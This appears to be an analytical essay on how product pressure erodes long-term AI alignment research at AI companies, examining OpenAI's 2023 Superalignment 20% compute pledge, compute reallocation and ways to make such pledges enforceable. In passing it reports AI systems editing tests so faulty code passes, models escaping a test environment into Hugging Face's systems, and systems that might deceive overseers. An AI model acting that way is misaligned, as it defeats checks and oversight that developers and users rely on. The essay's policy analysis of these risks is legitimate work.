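# Protecting long-term AI alignment research from commercial pressure

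## What long-term alignment research is and how product pressure reaches it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals. A small example is a coding assistant that edits the tests so that its faulty program passes them. The larger worry is about systems more capable than today's. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models this worry formally by assuming that a more capable system is both more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control.

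Long-horizon alignment research is work on making future, more capable AI systems pursue intended goals, with no expected payoff in the current product cycle. Much of it takes place inside companies that sell AI, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google, through its laboratory DeepMind. One reason is compute, the chips and chip time needed to train, study and run AI models. Commercial laboratories have more of it than even the top research universities, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By the paper's figures, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, and Google spent the same amount on DeepMind alone.

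The same companies also sell products and spend heavily on capability research, which aims to make models more powerful. Product pressure is the pull of launches, customers and revenue on a company's compute, staff and research agenda. Insulation is any arrangement that makes it harder to move resources from long-horizon research to products or capability research. Examples range from a simple budget line to a trust that elects company directors.

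### A long-horizon project and a near-term task

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, and pledged it a fifth of the compute the company then had. The team was to study how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. This is difficult partly because developers correct models by having people judge their answers, then training the models towards the answers those people prefer. The method works as long as the judges can tell good work from bad. When a model produces a program or an argument that they cannot check, training rewards whatever looks right to them.

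Researchers can study a version of this problem before those systems exist. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful AI model succeeded in controlling a more powerful one. The weaker model stands in for the human supervisor, and the stronger one for a system more capable than its supervisor. A successful experiment of this kind gives a company little to sell that quarter, and nobody can be sure that the result will apply to much stronger systems until somebody builds them.

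Other safety research addresses near-term harms. Before joining Anthropic, Andrea Vallone led research at OpenAI on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental-health distress, according to TechBriefly's (2026) summary of a Financial Times report. A team trying to reduce such harmful answers in a model about to ship has access to the model and knows which harm to look for. It can retrain the model and count the harmful replies before and after. The company also benefits soon, through safer users and fewer scandals.

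Commercial incentives therefore give near-term safety work some support. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value that its safety work creates for others. The paper covers harms such as toxicity, misuse and misinformation. The shortfall is probably larger for long-horizon research, because its main beneficiaries are people who will live with later systems and are not yet paying customers.

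*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that corporate safety research concentrates on alignment and pre-release testing, and gives less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. But "alignment" in that comparison includes work on the next model to ship. A company can employ many alignment researchers and still have few people working on anything beyond the next release.

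### The channels of pressure

Product pressure reaches alignment research most directly through chips, because every use of them competes with every other. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in a company filing quoted by Gan, and divides that pool among research, model development, customers and internal use. Safety researchers may well face more competition for chips from development of the next model than from paying customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and estimates that less than a third of it went on serving customers. Commercial pressure also works through the research budget, because the next model will be sold as a product.

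Kahn reports that OpenAI managers reassessed compute budgets every quarter. A team whose work may take years must then compete for chips again every three months against projects with launch dates. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, which the company called "flex" compute. Kahn's anonymous sources said executives routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests.

Such refusals need not reflect hostility to safety. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on large language models often got nothing, or too little to validate their ideas, and that the teams behind the video and image generators Sora and DALL-E felt neglected as well. OpenAI replied that pairing research with real-world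 deployment strengthens the science by speeding up feedback. That may be true of research whose results show up in deployment, but such feedback helps much less with questions about systems that nobody has deployed.

Hiring and retention are closely tied to access to chips. Fortune (2026), covering departures from the start-up Thinking Machines, quoted a former OpenAI researcher on the "insane packages" that drew people back to OpenAI. It also noted that the established laboratories often complain of too little data-centre capacity for open-ended research. High pay therefore tends to go to people with the skills needed for the next model, while a long-term researcher may get the salary without the computing capacity to do the work. Researchers in that position leave, and a programme can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024)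 that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term risks had left by August 2024.

Managers can also move the people who stay. When OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, it told the remaining members of the team of about 25 that they would get other posts in the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, then set out an approach with much more emphasis on testing models already in development, arguing that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". The argument is serious, but the approach ties researchers' time to the launch calendar. Researchers outside safety can be moved too. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relays a July 2026 Financial Times analysis, which found that within a year Google had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, the protein-structure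 system whose development earned a Nobel Prize.

Product pressure also reaches research, more slowly, through limits on publication. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before release. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The rules covered AI research in general, and these accounts do not single out alignment papers. Still, outsiders cannot check or build on alignment results they cannot read, and researchers who cannot publish have less to show their next employer. Approval can also shape content. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, wrote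 in his farewell message of a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and informal promotion, TechBriefly reports.

Promotion criteria have the least public evidence behind them, and the case for including them is mostly inference. If a company promotes people for features shipped or benchmark scores raised, a researcher whose project needs four years has little to show at each review. Some will move towards work that counts for promotion without a manager telling them to. Research on organisations describes a related effect called "ethical fading", in which people pay less attention to moral considerations as they concentrate on goals such as efficiency and growth. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) applies this idea to AI companies.

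### Research capacity, launch decisions and mission

Debates about safety at AI companies often conflate three aims that call for different protections. Protecting research capacity means keeping chips, people and time available for long-horizon work, and leaving researchers free to pursue questions that no launch depends on. Stopping an unsafe launch means withholding a particular model from the public until it meets some standard. Preserving a company's mission means holding its directors and owners to a stated purpose as the money at stake grows.

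The work of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, is part of launch decisions, not long-term alignment research. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). We can infer little from either account about how many people at OpenAI work on supervising much more capable systems. A company could test every model scrupulously and fund no long-term research, or run an excellent long-term programme and still release a dangerous model.

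Anthropic's legal structure protects a mission, but that mission doesn't specify how many chips or staff alignment research should get. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors could cite those words to support a large alignment budget, or a small one if they believed that staying at the frontier did more good.

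### Open reversal and quiet dilution

Companies sometimes publicly abandon their protection of long-term alignment research. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it and folded the work into broader research efforts. Leike resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Such a reversal is easy to date and somewhat embarrassing for the company. Other reorganisations are harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The merger might give safety researchers better access to models and chips, or it might leave them with nobody senior to argue for their budget.

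One way a company can quietly dilute a commitment to alignment research without openly breaking it is to redefine what counts. Suppose a company promises a tenth of its research compute to alignment, and later starts counting its misuse filters and pre-release tests towards the total. The reported figure stays the same while long-term work gets less compute. Outsiders would struggle to call this cheating, because the categories are hard to separate. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, concede that they cannot give a crisp definition of capability work. They propose counting any compute that improves capabilities at all as capability research, even if it also improves safety. A company with a looser rule could count the same experiments as safety research, and both figures would be defensible.

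A team's share of compute can also shrink because the company's total grows. A team guaranteed 1,000 chips in a company that owns 10,000 has 10% of them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. If the example company grew at that rate, it would own 90,000 chips after two years, and the team's 1,000 would be 1.1% of the total. A guaranteed percentage grows with the total. In Gan's scenario, total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% for safety doubles too.

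Whether the fall to 1.1% does harm depends on the type of research. Some theoretical work and some experiments on small models cost the same however large frontier models become. Experiments on the newest models grow more expensive with every generation, so a fixed allotment covers fewer of them each year. Gan's model is stricter, because in it safety learning depends on the share of compute that safety research receives, not the amount. The term "safety share" is ambiguous, since it can refer to research compute, money or staff, and a company may be generous by one measure but not by another.

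A team can also lose its influence while keeping its budget. Frimpong uses the term "ethics suppression" for oversight that formally exists but has little effect on decisions, and looks for it at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The mechanisms include review teams that can only advise, development cycles too short for proper discussion, and responsibility spread over so many departments that no one holds it. Frimpong works from corporate documents, public statements and reports, which can illustrate the pattern but cannot show how common it is. Although the subject is ethical review rather than research budgets, the parallel is close, since a research team may keep its name and director long after its requests have stopped influencing decisions.

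### Four questions for any arrangement

One test of an arrangement to protect alignment research is whether it binds the decision that allocates resources. Formal authority is the legal right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what is decided. A board may have formal authority without ever seeing how chips are divided among teams. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's vice-president of research told the Superalignment team that its requests had failed, and that the chief technology officer was among those who made the decisions. An arrangement that constrains only directors does not constrain decisions made by executives unless the directors step in.

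A commitment to protect alignment research should be judged partly by who can undo it. A chief executive can withdraw a personal promise in an afternoon, but ending a contract early usually takes the other party's consent, and repealing a statute takes a legislature. It also matters who can reinterpret the commitment, since whoever decides what counts as alignment research can make it meaningless without revoking it.

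Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company is keeping its commitment. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside AI laboratories, and it proposes to report how it allocates compute. Dean and Larsen would have an outside auditor verify such reports. Another proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, avoids disputes over what counts as safety research by requiring companies to publish, with limited exceptions, all code and outputs from their safety compute. A company would then have little reason to pass off capability research as safety work, because its competitors could read the results.

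Has the arrangement held under commercial pressure? Reserving chips for alignment is easy while other chips sit idle, so the real test is whether the reservation holds when customers are waiting or a rival has just released something better. Such moments are common. Anthropic says in the filing Gan cites that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. If an arrangement is only a year or two old, it may be too early to know whether it will hold.

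## The case for separating the research from products and the case against

The case for separating long-term alignment research from products rests on four premises. The research takes a long time to produce benefits, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company that funds it. Its results are hard to measure. Companies give too little weight to benefits that are delayed, shared with outsiders, and hard to measure. And a promise to protect the research anyway becomes harder to keep once competition intensifies. If all four are true, even a well-meaning company will tend to move chips and staff to products unless something restricts its later choices. However, some of the premises are less certain than others, and they do not apply to all alignment research.

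### Late and widely shared benefits

Economists have long argued that companies underinvest in basic research because competitors can use the discoveries without paying for them. Published alignment research fits this pattern.

However, some alignment research makes money quickly enough that a company needs no special arrangement to fund it. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) mentions a debate over whether RLHF "really" was safety research, given that it also generates economic value. Anthropic thinks it was, because later alignment methods built on it.

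Even where the benefits of alignment research arrive late and are shared, they don't by themselves justify separating it from products. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein point out in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (2008) that spillovers explain why somebody should subsidise basic research, but not why it should take place in a university instead of a company. A government could pay AI companies to do more alignment research. The case for separation therefore has to rest on how companies manage the research they fund.

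### Effort drifts to what managers can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays a bonus for the measurable task, the worker shifts attention towards it, and unrewarded tasks may get none. The paper's leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, an employer who needs both kinds of work may do best to pay a flat wage, even though a bonus would raise output on the measurable task. A flat wage works only if people like the job enough to do some of it without a bonus, which seems a fair assumption about alignment researchers.

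The same drift is likely among AI researchers whose promotion depends on benchmarks or launches, because progress towards supervising future systems has no comparable measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give the tasks that are hardest to measure to one worker and the easiest to another, with strong bonuses only for the second. They also find that employers should restrict side activities more tightly when the main work is hard to measure, since removing a tempting alternative can substitute for a reward. For an AI company, this suggests a long-horizon team with steady pay and a rule against lending its members to product launches.

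A separate alignment team whose work nobody can measure may produce little without anyone noticing. Separation also requires tasks that can be divided. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that a factory may be unable to separate speed from quality when the same worker is responsible for both. Similarly, the honesty of the next model to ship depends on many choices made during training, and if a separate team owned "alignment", the people making those choices would have only capability benchmarks to aim at. Research on how to supervise later systems is much easier to separate from product work.

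### When researchers should choose their own problems

Aghion and colleagues give a reason why a company might neglect early research even if it could capture every benefit. They model a line of research as a chain of stages that must all succeed to yield a product worth V. At each stage, scientists can follow a practical strategy, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that they may find more interesting but that does not advance the line. Having to follow the strategy they like less lowers their satisfaction by z, so they demand higher pay from an employer who will direct them. A university lets them choose, so it can pay them less, but they do the practical work only some of the time.

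At the last stage, direction is worth its extra cost when pV is greater than z. At earlier stages, success brings only the chance to go on to the next stage, which is worth less than V, so the condition is harder to meet the earlier the stage. Research is therefore better left free early on and directed later. In one of the paper's examples, which has eight stages, the best plan leaves the first three to academics and gives the line a 7.8% chance of success. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because the company has to pay higher wages and so hires fewer scientists. The paper also shows that a company choosing between a project two stages from a payoff and one five stages away may put all its scientists on the nearer project, even when the distant one would be worth more at academic wages.

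Long-horizon alignment research looks like the early end of such a chain, but the fit is imperfect. Wages are the main cost in the model, whereas in AI the chips may cost more than the people, and a researcher who accepts lower pay for more freedom still needs chips. If much more capable systems are only a few years away, some alignment work is already late-stage, and assigning everyone to the most urgent problem might be better than letting them follow their interests. The benefit in the model also comes from scientists choosing their own research, so a team separated from products but tightly directed by its own head would gain little of it.

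Companies can informally let researchers choose their own work. 3M and Google reportedly let certain employees spend a day a week on their own research. In the model, managers keep the formal authority to direct such work and hold back only when learning enough to intervene isn't worth the effort. Intervening becomes more worthwhile as a project approaches a payoff. An alignment team whose methods began to help the next AI model could expect closer direction for that reason alone.

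### A promise worth making and then worth breaking

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why good intentions may not be enough to keep a promise. In one example, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain. If people believed that the government would never pay for dams, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are there, the government's sensible choice will be to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Economists call it time inconsistency when the best plan today includes a future action that will no longer be best when the time comes. The problem arises because other people act on what they expect the planner to do later.

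A safety pledge can have the same structure. Suppose an AI company considers promising a block of chips to a long-horizon team for the coming year. Good researchers will join only if they are sure the company will keep its promise, and their arrival is immediately worth $50 million to the company in reputation and easier hiring. The team's use of the chips is worth another $60 million to the company. Using the chips for products instead is worth $40 million in a quiet year and $90 million if a rival launches something better. The two cases are equally likely.

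| Value to the company, $ million | Quiet year | Rival launches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise, chips go to products | 40 | 90 | 65 |
| Promise the company cannot break | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Promise the researchers believe, broken if a rival launches | 110 | 140 | 125 |

Before the year starts, making the promise is clearly rational. Once a rival has launched, the company keeps the $50 million whatever it does next, and it gains $30 million by taking the chips back. But the researchers can work this out too. If they expect the company to break its promise whenever a rival launches, they stay away, and the company makes an average of $65 million, which is $45 million less than if it could bind itself to keep the promise.

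Nobody in this example is dishonest or short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott likewise write that the reason to deny policymakers discretion is "not that they are stupid or evil". They recommend simple rules, so that any departure is obvious, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggest that economic policy rules passed by Congress should take effect only after two years.

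Concern for its reputation can sometimes hold a company to its promise as a binding rule would. If breaking the promise cost the company more than $30 million in later hiring and trust, it would keep its word. But the gain from breaking it grows as the chips become more valuable to products. If a rival's launch made the chips worth $150 million to products, breaking the promise would gain the company $90 million, and the same damage to its reputation might not deter it. Above $180 million, the company would do better on average to promise nothing. The public might still want the promise, since the $60 million counts only what the research is worth to the company.

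Companies also break promises for better reasons. A line of research may fail or a more important problem turn up, and a rigid rule would then protect the wrong work. The evidence that competition erodes such commitments is weaker than the theory. Frimpong's case studies of ethical oversight do not isolate competition as the cause, and Frimpong acknowledges that some organisations keep strong oversight under pressure.

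### The case for staying close to the product

Opponents of separation begin with access. Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for doing safety research on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones available:

- Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on written principles.
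- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic admitted that this strategy risks speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also argued that research alone is not enough, and that an organisation must know how to build new safety methods into real systems quickly. This last point supports integration as well as access, because safety methods only help if they reach the people training models.

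OpenAI's leaders made a related case in May 2024, after Jan Leike resigned and called for far more effort on preparing for the next generations of models. Brockman posted a reply from himself and Altman, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They wrote that nobody has a proven playbook for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, or can imagine every future scenario. They said OpenAI therefore needed "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They pointed to GPT-4, whose behaviour OpenAI had kept improving with lessons from its use.

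In their reply, Altman and Brockman emphasised models already in development, but they also promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales". They named scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check, among the hard problems still to solve, and accepted that safety might delay releases. They did not say how many chips or people the longer-term research would get, although resources had been much of Leike's complaint.

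OpenAI developed the argument in a 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, which describes safety as a science that learns from "iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles", meaning that developers release systems in steps and learn from each release. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the statement tilts the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, went further in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It objected that OpenAI's view implies that only companies like OpenAI can gather meaningful evidence about alignment. It also argued that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction,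 developers should wait until they know how to avoid that. MIRI's first objection is a little unfair, since "rather than just" leaves room for theory. Its second is harder to answer, because nobody could learn from a release that caused human extinction.

The best recent evidence for close contact with working systems comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, used the failures to design new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of its actions over a whole task, then restored limited access. A team working only from theory might never have thought of those failures. But the company found them through internal use, so they support giving researchers access to working models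 more than they support launching products. Anthropic's history also suggests that researchers can study a working model without a product launch. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and gave safety research priority over a public release.

Lessons from today's models may also not apply to later ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, warns in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that methods that work now "may not hold up tomorrow". Anthropic similarly wrote in 2023 that some problems might arise only once systems are smart enough to deceive people. A tight feedback loop is good at correcting failures that people notice, but it may miss those that a system hides.

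Another worry is that a separate team can lack influence. Kahn's sources said that when Superalignment lost Sutskever, it lost the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute. A team outside the main line of work can easily become dependent on one patron. One response is to spread the work across the company. *Hello World*, the opening post of OpenAI's alignment research blog, describes alignment and safety research as "the shared work of many teams", alongside dedicated ones. But sharing the work can leave nobody responsible for the long-term part. Superalignment's decline is also weak evidence against insulation, because the team had its own name and leaders but no secure resources, and still had to ask executives for chips.

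Separating alignment research from products could also limit its funding. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), OpenAI reorganised so that it could raise tens of billions of dollars for increasingly expensive AI projects. A company without products or investors on that scale might protect its alignment team well but have few chips to give it. One percent of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 comes to $89 million, while The Alignment Project, an international fund for outside research led by the UK institute, had raised £27 million in total when it announced its first grants. Commercial success makes large alignment budgets possible, but it also means a company gives up more revenue for every chip it uses for alignment instead of products.

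### Which research each argument covers

The case for integration is strongest for testing models before release and fixing failures in models in use. This work already has some commercial support, and separating it from the people who train and ship models would slow it down for little gain.

Theoretical work and experiments on small models have no product deadlines and little need for the newest systems, so Aghion and colleagues' case for letting researchers choose their own problems applies most directly to them. OpenAI partly accepts this argument. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it announced $7.5 million for outside research, including "conceptual approaches that can be pursued outside of frontier labs".

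New training methods provide examples for both cases. Anthropic notes that many are commercially valuable immediately, while others may be inefficient today and become useful only when models are more capable. Product teams will usually sponsor the first kind, but the second needs protection for as long as it seems to waste compute.

Both arguments apply fully to long-term experiments on frontier models, such as studying how they work internally or testing whether weaker supervisors can control stronger systems. The researchers need the newest models and a lot of compute, but their results come late and are hard to measure. If they move to a separate institution, they could lose access to those resources. Leaving their budget to product managers risks the drift toward easily measured work that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. The researchers need to work beside the people building the models,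 under an arrangement that makes it hard for those people to take away their chips or change their agenda.

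## The promise of reserved compute: OpenAI's 20% pledge

The most direct way to keep chips available to long-term alignment researchers is to reserve compute for their work in advance and rule out ordinary reallocation. OpenAI appeared to do this in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of its compute to Superalignment. People familiar with the Superalignment team say it never received anything near that much. OpenAI later described the promise more broadly, and the original wording was loose enough that the company may still be able to argue that it kept its word.

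### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening paragraph, it announced the new team and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later it gave a time frame, promising "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for aligning superintelligence. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute".

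The plan needed a lot of compute. OpenAI wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast scale to work out how to align more capable systems. To do this, researchers would train models on tasks too hard for people to judge and search the models' behaviour and internal workings for problems. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests detected the misalignment. OpenAI set itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

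The post also advertised jobs. OpenAI mentioned the 20% just before inviting researchers and engineers to join, and it told machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment that this was the time to switch. Leike said publicly that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Anyone weighing an offer from a university or a rival could reasonably have counted on that compute. This reliance exposed the pledge to the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott describe.

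### What the team received

The half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn said that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute. The team got far less through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives refused its requests for extra "flex" capacity. The team published some experiments, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

Under this procedure, executives could leave the pledge unmet without deciding to abandon it. With four years to deliver, they could assume at each quarterly review that the team would get its share later. A team of about 25 people might have struggled to use a fifth of OpenAI's compute in its first year, so a slow start would have been defensible. But the refused requests show that the team wanted more compute than it got.

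Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity in OpenAI, which did not respond to his request for comment. Leike supported part of their account under his own name when he resigned, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he gave no figures.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and the company then rehired him. One said that the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be right if the shortage began early and then worsened, and all of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never had close to 20%. The timing matters because if the shortage began with the crisis, more stable leadership might have been enough to protect the research. If it began earlier, OpenAI was already failing to provide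 the promised compute while one of the team's leaders was its chief scientist and sat on its board.

OpenAI folded the team into its wider research arm in May 2024. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes conceded that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. The move also made the pledge harder to check, because OpenAI no longer had a separate team whose allocation could be compared with the promised 20%.

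### How little 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never set clear rules for calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. News outlets also differed on which compute the pledge covered. The Decoder took it to mean 20% of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post wrote of compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips not yet delivered. The word "secured" is ambiguous because it can describe chips a company owns or chips it only has under contract.

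These differences become very large when a company grows quickly. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute when it makes the pledge and its fleet triples every year, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's growth. The percentages below are alignment's share of the whole fleet in each year. A unit-year is one unit running for one year.

| Hypothetical reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total, unit-years |
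|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20% of the whole fleet each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |
| 20 units each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 5 units each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |

The most generous reading provides forty times as much compute as the least generous. The words "to date" are evidence against reading the pledge as a share of the whole fleet, unless OpenAI already had contracts for all its later growth. Under every other reading in the table, alignment's share falls below 1% by the fourth year. OpenAI could even provide nothing for three years and supply the full amount in the fourth, using 0.7% of its fleet that year if it owed 20 unit-years in total, or 3% if it owed 80.

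Leaving most of the compute until late could be justified on research grounds, because OpenAI expected to need vast amounts only once it had an automated researcher to run. But the team needed chips early to build that system. Compute promised for later is also the easiest to withhold, because by the time it is due the company has already gained the publicity and the recruits. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year into the four-year pledge.

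In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on memos compiled by Sutskever and others, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew's summary, the article reported that the Superalignment team actually received around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

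How bad that figure is depends on the size of the fleet it is measured against. In the hypothetical company, 1% to 2% of the original fleet is one or two units, well short of even the five-unit reading. But a fleet that triples in a year reaches about 250 units after ten months, and 1% to 2% of that is 2.5 to 5 units. The top of that range would just meet the five-unit reading, though five units of older chips would be worth less. Both results are far below the 20 units that a new recruit would most naturally have expected in the first year.

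### The 2024 reinterpretation

On 22 July 2024, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety" and, if not, what the real percentage was. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), described a looser promise than OpenAI had made. It left out the words "secured to date" and referred to AI safety in general, where OpenAI had written about superintelligence.

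Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered nine days later that the company would keep its promise, NDTV (2024) reported. In his letter, Kwon described a commitment of "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety over several years. He wrote that OpenAI had always meant it for safety work across the company, not just for one team. Altman made much the same statement in a post on 1 August but left out the word "secured", so a reader could take him to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had. Because Kwon answered yes, the senators' question about the real percentage did not strictly apply, and he gave no current figure in his answer on the pledge.

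Kwon has a reasonable case that the compute was never meant for one team alone, because OpenAI wrote in its 2023 post that it expected many teams to contribute. His case for counting all safety work towards the pledge is much weaker. In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts on the safety of ChatGPT, misuse, disinformation and bias. If those efforts count towards the 20%, OpenAI can meet part of the pledge with work it was already doing.

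Economists and grant-makers use the term "additionality" for the part of a pledge that adds to what the giver would have spent anyway. Suppose a company already uses 12 of its 100 units of compute for misuse filters and pre-release tests. Promising another 20 units for superintelligence alignment would bring its safety total to 32. But if the promise is 20 units for safety work of any kind, the company needs to add only 8, and none of them has to go to long-term research.

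A wider category can also include new kinds of spending. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety. Its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cited early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring system added about a fifth to the compute needed for the work it covered.

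That 20% is an overhead on the riskiest current work and is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. But it could easily count toward "safety efforts across the entire company", the phrase in Altman's 2024 post. If the hypothetical company monitored a tenth of its fleet in the fourth year, the overhead would be 54 units. That is more than twice what the narrowest readings of the pledge require over all four years, and none of it would go to long-horizon research. The episode also suggests that OpenAI can find compute for safety quickly when a danger is immediate and visible.

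By May 2024, OpenAI had broken the pledge in any sense that mattered to the people it recruited. Executives had refused requests for chips from the team at the centre of the plan, and the company had then disbanded the team. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI still has time to comply, because the four years do not end until July 2027.

### Terms somebody could enforce

OpenAI has kept a more precise promise. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that gave the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's conduct, reports that the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. It calls this the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both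 boards. Adding a director is a much smaller concession than giving up a fifth of a company's chips, so precise wording alone might not have saved Superalignment's compute, but anyone could check whether the Foundation had made the appointment on time.

A compute pledge could be almost as definite. The figures in the right-hand column are only examples.

| Term | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | A version somebody could enforce |
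|---|---|---|
| Total | Compute "secured to date" | 5% of all the compute the company uses, owned or rented, adjusted for chip performance |
| Period | Four years, with no schedule | Every quarter for four years |
| Recipient | Superintelligence alignment, by "many teams" | A named programme, with a written definition of the work that counts |
| Priority in a shortage | Not stated | Last to be cut |
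| Reporting duty | Not stated | Quarterly figures for the programme and for the total |
| Remedy | Not stated | Automatic payment for any shortfall |

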